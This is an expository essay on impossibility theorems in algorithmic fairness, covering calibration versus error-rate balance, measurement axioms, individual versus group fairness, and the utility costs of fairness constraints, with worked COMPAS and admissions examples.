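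*Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* gives a lower bound on the gaps in error rates between groups, given an assumption about how a model's predictions are distributed. Either the gap in false negative rates is at least as large as the gap in rates of positive outcomes, or the gap in false positive rates is at least as large as the gap in rates of negative outcomes.

### Which assumptions matter

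Several of the model's assumptions look restrictive but do not weaken the result. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the exact odds for every feature vector are known, so the conflict does not come from poor estimates. They also assume that the scoring procedure does not use group membership directly, but a court could not escape the theorem by using race openly and scoring each group separately. As they point out, the features may themselves reveal the group. One can split every feature vector in two, so that "aged 30 with two prior arrests" becomes one entry for group A and another for group B, and the proof goes through unchanged. Separate scoring can therefore fix a score that is badly calibrated for one group without making the three conditions compatible.

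The result depends on all three conditions applying to the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) instead requires the scores to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on them to have equal error rates across groups, and both conditions can be satisfied together.

The most important assumption is that the recorded outcome is correct. The theorem itself doesn't need this assumption, because it holds for any set of labels, wherever they came from. But Kleinberg and colleagues' reasons for wanting balance depend on the labels being true. For example, the complaint that people "have done nothing to warrant" a higher score does not apply to someone who committed a crime and was never caught.

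For example, suppose 40% of each group reoffends and a score predicts this perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who will reoffend and 0 to everyone else. Police catch every reoffender in group A but only half of those in group B, so the recorded base rates are 40% and 20%. Only half of the people in group B who scored 1 have a new arrest, so the score looks badly calibrated. People with no new arrest have an average score of 0.25 in group B and 0 in group A, so the score also looks harsh on innocent people in group B. An auditor using arrest records would conclude that a perfect score was biased against the group that police catch less often.

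In medicine the label can be much more reliable. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test that estimates whether someone carries a disease that is more common in women than in men, where laboratory work could settle who the carriers are. Any imperfect test must do at least one of three things: misstate the risk for one sex, give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other, or do the same for carriers. The conflict therefore remains even without a dispute about policing, though it is less obvious that anyone has been wronged. A healthy woman gets a higher estimate because she resembles carriers more closely than most healthy men do, and whether that is unfair presumably depends on how the clinic uses the estimate.

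### No recommendation, and one partial escape

Kleinberg and colleagues infer that, outside the special cases, critics can find a reasonable ground for calling any set of risk scores biased, whether a computer or a person assigned them. They write that they do not mean to recommend how to handle the conflict or to judge which conditions a particular tool violates.

They are not entirely neutral, though. They call calibration "clearly crucial" for a risk tool, but say only that it may still be important to know when a tool violates the balance conditions. They also suggest that where one kind of error is much more serious than the other, one could keep calibration and require balance only in the class where errors are more serious. Both remarks are normative premises that don't follow from the theorem.

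They left open when that compromise is possible. Pleiss and colleagues, who included Kleinberg and Raghavan, answered this a year later. If each group already has the best calibrated score that anyone can find for it, the only way to equalize errors is to increase them in the group with the smaller errors. Their method picks some members of that group at random and replaces those members' scores with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration because a random selection from the group contains positives at the base rate. Under their assumptions, it is also the best method.

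In the invented county, people who were not rearrested have an average score of 0.375 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Raising group B's average to 0.375 takes the most extreme version of the method, which gives all 80 members of group B a score of 0.375 and so makes the score useless for telling them apart. The gap among people who *were* rearrested would also double, from 0.125 to 0.25. If group A's average had been any higher, even this version could not have made the two groups' averages equal. Pleiss and colleagues found their own method unsatisfactory because most practitioners would object to withholding information about people at random in a courtroom or a hospital. They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

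### Weaker conditions and other pairs

The proof uses very little of what calibration requires. It needs only each group's average score to equal its base rate, so a score that is far off at every level still falls under the theorem if its errors cancel out within each group. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, weaken the requirement further. A score tracks base rates if the difference between its average and the base rate is the same in both groups. A tool that overstated everyone's risk by ten points would qualify. The conflict remains, because if (1 − p)x + py − p has the same value for both groups, subtracting one group's expression from the other's leaves

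(p_A − p_B)(y − x − 1) = 0

With different base rates, y − x must be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

A court that achieves balance with an imperfect score must therefore misjudge the two groups' average risk by different amounts. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and in both groups the average score is 0.3 for people who are not rearrested and 0.5 for people who are. The overall averages are then 0.4 for the first group and 0.34 for the second. The score understates the first group's risk by 10 percentage points and overstates the second group's by 14.

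Matsui Smola and Smola trace this whole family of conflicts to the law of total expectation, the rule that a group's overall average is the average of its positives and its negatives, weighted by how many there are of each. When base rates differ, it has these consequences for scores:

- A score with both calibration and error-rate balance at every cutoff must predict perfectly.
- A score with both statistical parity and error-rate balance at every cutoff carries no information about the outcome.
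- No score has both statistical parity and calibration, as the first section showed.

The conflict between parity and error-rate balance has a short proof. Error-rate balance means that, at any cutoff, both groups have the same share T of positives above it and the same share F of negatives above it. A group with base rate p then has a share pT + (1 − p)F above the cutoff. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, parity requires 0.5T + 0.5F = 0.2T + 0.8F, so T = F. People who will be rearrested are then as likely to score above the cutoff as people who won't be.

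The size of each conflict depends on how good the predictions are. Let s be y − x, the amount by which positives outscore negatives on average. A calibrated score must have a weighted balance gap equal to the base-rate gap times 1 − s, while under a balanced score the groups' overall averages must differ by the base-rate gap times s. If base rates are 12 points apart and the score is weak, with an s of 0.2, calibration leaves a balance gap of nearly 10 points, and balance leaves the groups' averages 2.4 points apart. With a very accurate score, the balance gap would be small and the difference in averages large. Criminal risk scores are weak predictors, so balance conflicts mostly with calibration and comes quite close to statistical parity.

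### Features that hide the group

Some computer scientists have tried to avoid the problem by changing the data before anyone builds a model. In *fair representation learning*, a program called an encoder converts each person's data into a new set of features that contain as little information as possible about the person's group. The researchers hope that any model built on those features will automatically be fair.

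Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit on this. Suppose the new features have the same distribution in both groups overall, and also when positives and negatives are compared separately. If the base rates differ, the features are then independent of the outcome, and no model built on them can predict it. The proof applies the argument just given for T and F to every function of the features. Either condition can be met without the other, and an encoder that gives everyone the same row of numbers meets both.

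Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that the search for features both fair and useful may be "rather futile", but their own approximate version of the theorem is less pessimistic. For a yes-or-no rule, it limits how far the share of positives flagged can exceed the share of negatives flagged in either group. The limit is the difference between groups in the share flagged plus the larger of the differences in the two error rates, with the total divided by the base-rate gap.

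In ProPublica's Broward County data, COMPAS flagged 72% of Black defendants with a new arrest and 45% of those without one, a difference of 27 points. For white defendants the difference was 29 points. For a rule this informative, with base rates 12 points apart, the bound requires the two gaps between the groups' flag rates, one among defendants with a new arrest and one among those without, to add up to at least about 3.5 points. COMPAS's gaps were more than 20 points each. The bound therefore does not exclude a rule that matches COMPAS on both groups with much smaller gaps, though it does not show that such a rule exists. It requires large gaps only when the base rates are far apart or the predictions are much better than COMPAS's.

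### The Pokémon theorem

These conflicts all concern named criteria, and an auditor might respond by checking more of them. Miconi (2017) had already concluded in *A note on the impossibility of "fairness"* that any imperfect predictor can be portrayed as unfair from some perspective, unless the predictor is trivial. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem, outlined in the first section, similarly shows that if two groups with different features pass every test on a finite list, they always fail some other test.

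The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups pass it if the arrow has no component in that direction. If they pass every listed criterion, the arrow is at right angles to all of those directions. But it still has some length, so its own direction is a criterion that the groups fail. The authors acknowledge that this linear algebra is elementary. The statistical work is choosing a space in which two different distributions never produce an arrow of length zero.

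They also prove that, for any finite list of criteria, two groups can meet every criterion and still differ. For example, the only criterion might be that both groups have the same average number of prior arrests. In one group, a third of people have no prior arrests, a third have one and a third have two. In the other, half have none and half have two. Both averages are 1, so the groups pass. But a rule that flags anyone with a prior arrest would flag 67% of the first group and 50% of the second. For a list of m criteria, they divide the possible features into m + 2 ranges and shift people among them. Keeping the total and all m averages fixed imposes m + 1 equations on m + 2 unknowns, so some shift always changes the group without changing any result on the list.

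The construction needs data that can take infinitely many values. In the example, adding one more criterion, an equal share of people with no prior arrests, would ensure that the distributions match, because two numbers determine a distribution over three values. Similarly, nine comparisons can show whether a ten-point score like COMPAS's has statistical parity at every cutoff. Comparing the underlying features this way would be impractical, because even if each of COMPAS's 137 questions had only two possible answers, there would be more than 10⁴¹ combinations.

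However, a short list of criteria can capture most of the difference between two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola tested criteria chosen to follow the main directions of variation in three datasets, without looking at how the groups differed. Capturing all but 10% of the squared distance between the groups took 12 criteria for men and women in income data, 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data, and only 2 for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Checking averages alone is less reassuring, because a statistical test could still tell the groups apart in all three datasets after they were matched to have the same average for every feature. None of these figures measures unfairness, since the remaining 10% could be a trivial difference or the one that matters most.

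Concluding that a model may be unfair also requires the premise, noted earlier, that any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness. Yet the version of the theorem about features involves no model. It compares two populations, so the test would fail even if nobody had built a score. The premise also looks odd in light of one of the paper's own results, which describes two groups with the same base rate, the same distribution of scores, the same error rates at every cutoff and equally good calibration, but different features. Under the theorem, that difference is a failed criterion, though a defendant in either group would have trouble identifying anything wrong with the score.

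For a yes-or-no rule, the base rate, false positive rate and false negative rate determine what shares of a group are true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. If two groups match on these three rates, they also match on every other measure that depends only on decisions and outcomes.

The premise still has some merit. Suppose a rule flagged people with long records in group A and people from poor neighbourhoods in group B, and the overall rates were equal. Many people would call this unfair, but a checklist with no entry for neighbourhood would miss it. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof that nothing is wrong. It does not show which further test is worth adding, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters "depends on the application".

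They nonetheless conclude that where groups differ greatly, algorithmic approaches are "not the right solution" and a policy intervention is needed, such as openly treating the groups differently or using separate scoring rules. Their example is Wisconsin's separate COMPAS scales for men and women, which the state's supreme court upheld in *State v. Loomis*. Their conclusion depends on a judgment about which differences are unfair and what would remedy them. The example also fits the conclusion poorly, because separate scales are still algorithmic scores. They can make a score mean the same thing for men and women, but the 2016 theorem still applies if men and women have different base rates.

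## Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian's axioms about measurement

The proofs about COMPAS compare scores with recorded outcomes but don't model whether the records are accurate. Friedler and colleagues include the gap between a quality and its measurement in their model. They argue that a decision-maker can't know which kind of fairness to aim for without first deciding what to believe about the data.

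### Three spaces

Their running example is a college admissions office that wants to judge applicants on qualities such as intelligence, diligence and grit (perseverance towards a goal). Nobody can observe these qualities directly. The *construct space* describes each applicant by their true qualities. The *observed space* describes the same people by the data in their files, such as test scores, school grades and answers to a questionnaire about grit. The *decision space* contains the office's decisions, which may be a yes or no, or a prediction of how well someone will do.

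Each space has its own measure of distance between people. Two applicants are close in the construct space if they are about equally suited to the college, and close in the observed space if their files look alike. In the decision space, when the decision is yes or no, the distance is 0 if they get the same answer and 1 if they don't.

The office has to choose what goes into the construct space, including the age at which a quality counts. Ability at the time of application and potential at birth are different constructs, and an applicant could rank high on one and low on the other.

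### The two axioms

"What you see is what you get" means that measurement changes no distance by more than a small amount ε. For every pair of applicants p and q:

|d_construct(p, q) − d_observed(p, q)| ≤ ε

Friedler and colleagues suggest thinking of ε as about 0.01. This is a strict limit, because one applicant who took the test with a fever can be enough to exceed it.

"We're all equal" means that any two groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities. The axiom requires the *earthmover distance*, also called the Wasserstein distance, between the two distributions to be less than ε. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance one would have to move the sand to turn one pile into the other. Individuals within a group can still differ by any amount.

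This axiom has a factual reading and a policy reading. On the factual reading, the groups are about equally able, so any large gap in test scores comes from the measurement. On the policy reading, the groups may differ now, but the difference is attributed to things that applicants could not control, such as the quality of the local school, and the college should decide as if it did not exist. Friedler and colleagues use a single axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. But the factual reading is a modelling assumption and may be false. No measurement could refute the policy reading, because it is a normative premise.

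The two axioms can both be true, if the groups' records are similar, and they can both be false. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) treats them as contradictory because it considers cases where recorded outcomes differ between groups.

### The same scores under each axiom

Suppose a college has 60 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and knows only their test scores.

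| Test score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 85 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 75 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 65 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 55 | 0 | 10 |

An office that accepts "what you see is what you get" should admit everyone who scored at least 80, which means 50 members of group A and 10 of group B. Group B's scores have the same distribution as group A's, but ten points lower, and an office that accepts "we're all equal" will attribute this difference to the test. It should admit 30 people from each group, with a cutoff of 85 for group A and 75 for group B.

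The policies differ only in their decisions on the 20 members of group A who scored 80 and the 20 members of group B who scored 75. If the scores are accurate, the separate cutoffs reject the 20 from group A in favour of weaker applicants. If the test lowers every group B member's score by ten points, the 20 from group B should have scored 85, and the common cutoff rejects them in favour of weaker applicants.

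"We're all equal" supports admitting equal numbers, but it doesn't determine which 30 members of group B to admit. To choose them, the office also has to believe that the test ranks people correctly within the group.

### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed the standard now called *individual fairness*, that similar people should get similar treatment. In Friedler and colleagues' version, a rule is fair if any two people within ε of each other in the construct space get decisions within ε′ of each other.

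Their first theorem is that this is achievable if "what you see is what you get" holds. Take two applicants whose true distance is at most ε. If measurement adds at most δ, their files are at most ε + δ apart. If the office's rule adds at most δ′ to any distance, their decisions are at most ε + δ + δ′ apart. (The paper states the final tolerance as a function of δ and δ′ only, but it has to depend on ε too.) Without the axiom, the argument fails at the step from person to file. If group B's test scores are ten points too low, two equally able applicants can have scores ten points apart, and a rule that follows the scores faithfully will carry that difference into the decisions.

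The proof only requires that the rule not push similar people far apart, but Friedler and colleagues want it to preserve distances in both directions, so that it also keeps dissimilar people apart. Such a rule may not exist. For example, suppose one applicant is outstanding at mathematics, one at languages and one at music, and each is at distance 1 from the other two. Placing all three on a single scale of predicted performance changes at least one of these distances by at least a third.

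### Yes-or-no decisions

The paper's impossibility theorem is that no yes-or-no rule is individually fair, even with accurate data, unless it gives everyone the same answer. The idea is that two nearly identical applicants will fall on opposite sides of the cutoff and get opposite answers.

The published proof that such a pair must exist relies on the claim that the decision rule is injective, meaning that no two applicants get the same decision. That is impossible with 200 applicants and two possible decisions. The conclusion can also be false. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, every applicant scores below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the college admits those above 0.7. Any two applicants within 0.2 of each other then get the same decision, so if the scores are accurate, the rule is fair at that tolerance.

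The theorem needs an observed space without gaps. Suppose a chain of applicants, each within δ of the next, connects a rejected applicant to an admitted one. Two neighbours in the chain must then get different decisions. Their files are at most δ apart, so their true distance is at most δ + ε, and the rule is unfair at that tolerance. The paper gives δ − ε instead, but the axiom only justifies adding the measurement error ε, not subtracting it.

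A college with thousands of applicants will have somebody at practically every score near its cutoff, so the repaired theorem applies to it. A department choosing two scholars from a shortlist of nine might well have a gap in the scores near its cutoff, and then the theorem would not apply. Where the theorem applies, every pass mark counts as unfair, even one on a perfect test.

Dwork and colleagues had already avoided this problem by using chance. Their rule gives each person a probability of each decision, and the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them:

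|Pr(admit x) − Pr(admit y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a college could meet the condition by admitting each applicant with a probability equal to their score. Applicants with scores of 0.80 and 0.81 would have chances of 80% and 81%. One might still be admitted and the other rejected, so the college has to hold that fairness is about chances rather than results. Many other rules meet the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues show how to compute the rule that meets it and best serves the institution's goals.

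A ranking is also more gradual than a yes or no, though a college that ranks applicants would still have to choose a cutoff. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) applies the three spaces to rankings, with a position in the list as the decision.

The guarantee can fail when a process has several stages. Suppose the college interviews each applicant with a probability equal to their score, then admits each interviewee with a probability also equal to their score. Applicants with scores of 0.9 and 1.0 differ by ten percentage points at each stage, as the condition allows, but their overall chances of admission are 81% and 100%, a difference of 19 points. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a set of Cambridge course notes, Chiodo (2026) warns students that combining fair algorithms does not necessarily produce a fair one.

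### Treating groups alike

The third theorem concerns non-discrimination, as Friedler and colleagues define it. They measure how much the distances between groups change from the construct space to the decisions, and divide this by how much the distances within groups change. A process is non-discriminatory if this ratio, the *group skew*, stays below a chosen threshold. A group fairness mechanism gives every group nearly the same distribution of decisions, which is approximate statistical parity.

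Under the "we're all equal" axiom, such a mechanism guarantees non-discrimination. The groups are within ε of each other in the construct space by the axiom and within ε′ in the decision space by design, so the distance between them changes by at most max(ε, ε′). If distances within groups change by at least δ, the skew is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ.

Friedler and colleagues shift every point at random by up to δ, because the ratio would otherwise divide by zero if distances within groups did not change at all. They call this case unlikely, but a test that lowers the score of every member of group B by ten points is an example of it. With ε and ε′ both at 0.01, a δ of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.1, and a δ of 0.001 gives a bound of 10. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends partly on how much noise the analyst adds, which is not a fact about the applicants.

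The theorem assumes nothing about how the college measured anyone, because group skew compares whole distributions regardless of who gets which decision. This makes the theorem general but rather weak. A college could admit the 30 weakest members of group B and the same guarantee would hold. Dwork and colleagues showed why statistical parity is not enough with a similar example, in which an institution might deliberately choose unqualified members of a group to build a case for excluding the group later.

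The theorem requires "we're all equal" as well as biased data to justify equal admission rates. Biased data alone are not enough, because a test may exaggerate a gap that is partly real. Equal rates would then discriminate, by this definition, against the group that is actually stronger.

Friedler and colleagues conclude from these results that one must choose between individual fairness, if the data are accurate, and group fairness, if they are biased. This seems too simple. They classify Dwork and colleagues as believing "what you see is what you get", but Dwork and colleagues never required the distance between people to come from raw scores. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distance, and mentioned that some colleges add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, a standardized admissions test. If the invented college added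 ten points to every score in group B, it could treat people with similar corrected scores similarly and also admit the groups at equal rates.

Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that, if no two people are more than a distance of 1 apart, the largest gap in admission rates that any individually fair rule can produce is the earthmover distance between the groups. If the groups are close on the corrected scale, treating similar people similarly is enough to bring the groups' admission rates close together. Equal rates therefore conflict more with the use of uncorrected scores than with fairness to individuals.

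### What could decide between the axioms

Chiodo imagines a rejected job applicant who sues a company for discrimination, and the company responds that it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. A judge could then ask which axiom the proof assumed and what evidence supports it.

The scores do not provide that evidence, because every statistic that the college could compute from its table is the same whether group B is less able or the test is biased. Data on more applicants would not help. The table also fits a third explanation, in which group B may have gone to worse schools, so that its members are less prepared but would have scored ten points more with group A's schooling. In that case the test measures preparation accurately, and the groups have equal potential. The office then has to decide whether it is selecting for preparation or potential, and it cannot settle that by studying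 the test.

Later performance is an obvious check on test scores. If students from group B who scored 75 do as well at college as students from group A who scored 85, the test probably understated the ability of the group B students. Cleary's standard for test bias works this way. But college results are also measurements. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, consider a university that counts students as successful only if they graduate within six years, although for social and economic reasons some groups may have more members who take longer but still succeed. A college also has no results for the applicants it rejected.

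Researchers can examine the test itself. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal SAT questions function differently for African-American test takers. Studies of this kind usually compare people with the same overall score and look for questions on which one group does worse. They can find unfair questions, but not a bias that lowers a group's performance equally on every question, because they use the overall score to decide who is comparable.

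Evidence about how a record was produced may be more useful. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from Reuben Binns in which women have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have allowed men more delays, which would make the record biased. Alternatively, women may more often be single parents, who find repayment harder. The record would then be accurate, but the difference may still be unjust. A bank's own files could show whether it gave men more time.

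Such evidence will often suggest that a gap is partly real. Yeom and Tschantz think neither axiom is likely to hold in practice, and introduce a number α for the share of the observed gap that reflects a true difference. "We're all equal" corresponds to an α of 0, and "what you see is what you get" implies an α of 1. Their test allows a gap in decisions of at most α times the observed gap. In the invented college, 50% of group A and 10% of group B scored at least 80, a gap of 40 percentage points. If half of that gap is real, admission rates may differ by up to 20 percentage points, so the college could admit 40 applicants from group A and 20 from group B. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high can permit a larger gap in decisions than the true gap.

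Yeom and Tschantz would set α "through social research and public dialogue". Research can help estimate how much of a gap is real. Deciding what to do about the real part is a separate question, better suited to public dialogue.

### Which group criteria trust the data

Friedler and colleagues' 2016 paper uses "group fairness" to mean something close to statistical parity. Error-rate balance also compares groups, but it depends on the opposite axiom. Yeom and Tschantz show this with a standard they call *disparity amplification*. A rule violates the standard if the gap between groups in its decisions is larger than the gap in their true quality.

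When outcomes are yes-or-no, a rule with error-rate balance admits a share pT + (1 − p)F of a group with base rate p, as the previous section showed. Here T and F are the shares of future successes and future failures that the college admits. The admission rates of groups A and B therefore differ by (p_A − p_B)(T − F). Since T − F lies between −1 and 1, this gap is never larger than the gap in base rates, so error-rate balance prevents amplification if the recorded outcomes are true. But if the groups are in fact equal, any gap in admission rates is amplification, and only statistical parity prevents it.

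Predictive parity sets no such limit, whichever axiom holds. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B would succeed. A college could satisfy predictive parity while admitting 90% of group A and 10% of group B, if about 51% of those admitted and 39% of those rejected in each group would succeed. Yeom and Tschantz take this as a reason to prefer error-rate balance. Their argument is persuasive only to people who already think that gaps in selection rates are what matters, and defenders of predictive parity generally don't.

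*The (Im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2021), the later version of the original paper, uses four spaces instead of three, separating true from recorded outcomes as well as true from recorded features. An admissions office can then trust its applicants' school records while doubting that first-year grades measure success, or the reverse. The later version omits the original's theorem about yes-or-no decisions.

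The 2021 version also takes a firmer position, arguing that the evidence of bias in education and criminal justice is so extensive that taking data there at face value is unreasonable. Even if that is right, biased data alone do not establish the "we're all equal" axiom.

### Whether the axioms settle the moral question

Hertweck and colleagues object that "fairness" and "non-discrimination" in these theorems are mathematical definitions with moral names. They also think one axiom should not cover both equal ability and equal potential, and they add a fourth space for people's potential at birth. In their view, the most natural moral rule behind the theorems is that an institution should use statistical parity exactly when the groups have equal potential at birth and the gap comes from mismeasurement or from unjust social conditions. They offer two counterexamples to this rule.

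In one example, a painful disorder that shortens life is more common in one group because discrimination has left its members living near polluting factories. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The rule requires equal treatment rates across groups. But this would mean leaving someone ill or giving a healthy person migraines, and nobody has any reason to prefer that to following the test.

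In the other example, rescue drones go out after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other in the suburbs, so a system that maximises lives saved makes city residents perhaps ten times as likely to be rescued. There is no measurement error, and no injustice led people to live where they do. Hertweck and colleagues still think that fairness requires moving towards equal chances of rescue, though they admit that this one is less robust as an example.

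The example of the disorder refutes the general rule, but it may not apply to college admissions. It works because the therapy is good only for people who have the disorder, whereas most rejected applicants would have liked a place. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a place at too demanding a university can harm a student, but that is a weak answer to someone who missed the cutoff by one point. An extra mathematics class for first-year students is more like the therapy. If bad schools had left more members of one group needing the class, giving each group the same share of the seats would leave some students without help and put others in a class they didn't need.

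## Proofs that fairness constraints make decisions worse

A court or college that adopts a fairness criterion rules out some policies it could otherwise have chosen. If one of those was the best policy by some measure, the institution will do worse by that measure. Several proofs show which policies the common criteria exclude and what the institution loses. The results depend heavily on how researchers define a good decision, and some critics object that researchers rarely defend their definition.

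### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, consider a court deciding whom to detain before trial. Each defendant has a probability p of committing a violent crime if released, given everything the court can see. Detaining someone who would have committed such a crime prevents one crime. Every detention also has a cost c, measured in prevented crimes. If c is 0.2, the court is willing to detain up to five people to prevent one crime. The *immediate utility* of a policy is the expected number of crimes it prevents, minus c for each person it detains. Per defendant, this is

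u(d) = E[d(X) × (p − c)]

where d(X) is the probability that the policy detains someone with features X.

If c is 0.2, detaining a defendant whose risk is 30% adds 0.1 to the total, and detaining one whose risk is 10% subtracts 0.1. To maximize the total, the court should therefore detain everyone whose risk is at least c and release everyone else. Race isn't in the formula, so the threshold is the same for defendants of every race.

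The theorem also gives the best policy under three fairness criteria. Under statistical parity, the court must detain the same share of each group, and it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members of each. If the groups have different distributions of risk, detaining the riskiest 30% of each requires a different risk threshold for each group. Conditional statistical parity requires equal detention rates only among defendants who match on some legitimate factor, such as the number of prior convictions, so the threshold depends on both the group and that factor.

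The proof for the third criterion, equal false positive rates, is harder. Suppose a policy detains 100 members of a group who each have a 10% risk and releases 180 members of the same group who each have a 50% risk. If the court instead releases the 100 and detains the 180, it releases 90 people who would not have offended and detains 90 others who would not have offended, so the false positive rate stays the same. It also releases 10 future offenders and detains 90. In total, it detains 80 more people and prevents 80 more crimes, a gain of 80 × (1 − c). Any policy that detains lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people from the same group allows a swap of this kind, so the best policy must have a risk threshold for each group.

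No policy that meets a fairness constraint can beat the best policy overall, so a constraint can make decisions worse. That is clear without the theorem, which adds that unless the group thresholds happen to coincide, the court will detain one of two equally risky defendants and release the other because they belong to different groups.

This conflict can remain when base rates are equal, one of the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. In an earlier example, half of each group would be rearrested, but everyone in group A had a 50% risk, while half of group B had a 90% risk and half had a 10% risk. A threshold of 60% detains nobody in group A and half of group B.

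### The estimates for Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants to estimate how much worse fairness constraints make decisions. They counted only arrests for violent crime within two years, and trained their own risk model, which did not use race and predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Every policy they compared detained 30% of defendants. In the table, "low-risk" detainees are people the single-threshold policy would have released.

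| Criterion | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

Each policy detains 300 of 1,000 defendants. Under statistical parity, about 51 of those detained are low-risk people held in place of riskier defendants.

The single threshold also has a drawback. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report (under "The cost of public safety") that it detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who are not arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% and 14%, respectively.

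The estimated increases in crime are relative to the best single-threshold policy, which Broward County was not using. They therefore do not show that crime would rise if the county replaced its judges' decisions with a policy that met one of the criteria.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the right choice is unclear but add a legal argument for the single threshold. Separate thresholds classify people by race, so American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard of review.

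### What the single threshold depends on

The case for a single threshold assumes that the scores use all the relevant information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example of an official who wants to release every white defendant. In each racial group, 20% of defendants will reoffend. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The official then detains anyone whose score is above 30%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains only Black defendants.

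The recorded outcomes matter just as much. Suppose two defendants from different groups each have a 30% chance of committing a violent crime. Police arrest every offender in group A but only two-thirds of offenders in group B, so a model trained on arrests gives the two defendants scores of 30% and 20%. With a single threshold of 25%, the court detains the first and releases the second. To treat equal risks of crime equally, it would need a threshold of 25% for group A and about 17% for group B. The theorem still holds, but when applied to crime instead of arrests, it supports separate thresholds on the scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it smaller for serious crimes.

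The utility function also assumes that every detention does the same amount of harm. If the harm of detaining a sole caretaker of young children is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the court should detain such caretakers only if their risk is at least 40%. Immediate utility also leaves out long-term effects, such as a detained defendant losing a job and becoming more likely to offend later.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend single thresholds more generally. They argue that decision-makers should usually treat people of similar risk alike, based on the most accurate estimates available, even if these use sex or race. Women are less likely to commit violent crimes than men with similar records, for example, so a score that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. But Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold can be wrong when decisions have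 wider effects. A lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by using different standards for different groups, and a college might benefit all its students by admitting a diverse class.

### Causal criteria and Pareto dominance

A college that values diversity needs a different utility function. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues prove a result that covers many such functions. Sharad Goel worked on both this paper and the 2017 theorem.

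They study criteria that depend on cause and effect. Some concern the effects of decisions. For example, *counterfactual equalized odds* requires a college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Other criteria concern the effects of race. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that applicants would have had the same chance of admission if their race had been different, taking into account how race might have affected their schooling and test scores. *Path-specific fairness* applies this requirement only to some of the ways race affects a decision. A college might allow race to affect admission through how well prepared applicants are, but not through the effect of access to coaching on test scores.

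A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could afford another policy that everyone in a given set of people strictly prefers. The theorem applies to sets of people whose preferences meet two conditions:

- They agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all, if there is room.
- They agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group.

They can still disagree about how much to favour one group over another. In the paper's main example, the value of admitting an applicant is

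u(x) = Pr(graduates if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

The target group might be one underrepresented in higher education. Each person can choose any λ of zero or more, so the set includes people who care only about graduation and people who care a great deal about diversity. It excludes anyone who counts membership of the target group against an applicant.

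If a college admits a weaker applicant and rejects a stronger one from the same group, everyone in the set would prefer to swap them. A policy can therefore avoid being dominated only if it has a threshold for each group. With two groups, filling the available places determines one threshold once the college has chosen the other. Equalizing admission rates among applicants who would graduate then determines both, so the rates among those who would not graduate can be equal only by coincidence.

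Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every population, any policy that meets counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. They prove the same for counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and conditional principal fairness, under some technical conditions. In an appendix, they extend the result to ordinary error-rate balance.

### What "almost every" means

Suppose a population has only three possible combinations of features and outcomes. The shares of people with each combination add up to 1, so every possible population corresponds to a point in a triangle. A statement holds for almost every population if the exceptions have zero area, as a line across the triangle does. A point drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over the triangle then has zero probability of being an exception. With more combinations, the triangle becomes a shape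 with more dimensions, and "area" becomes volume.

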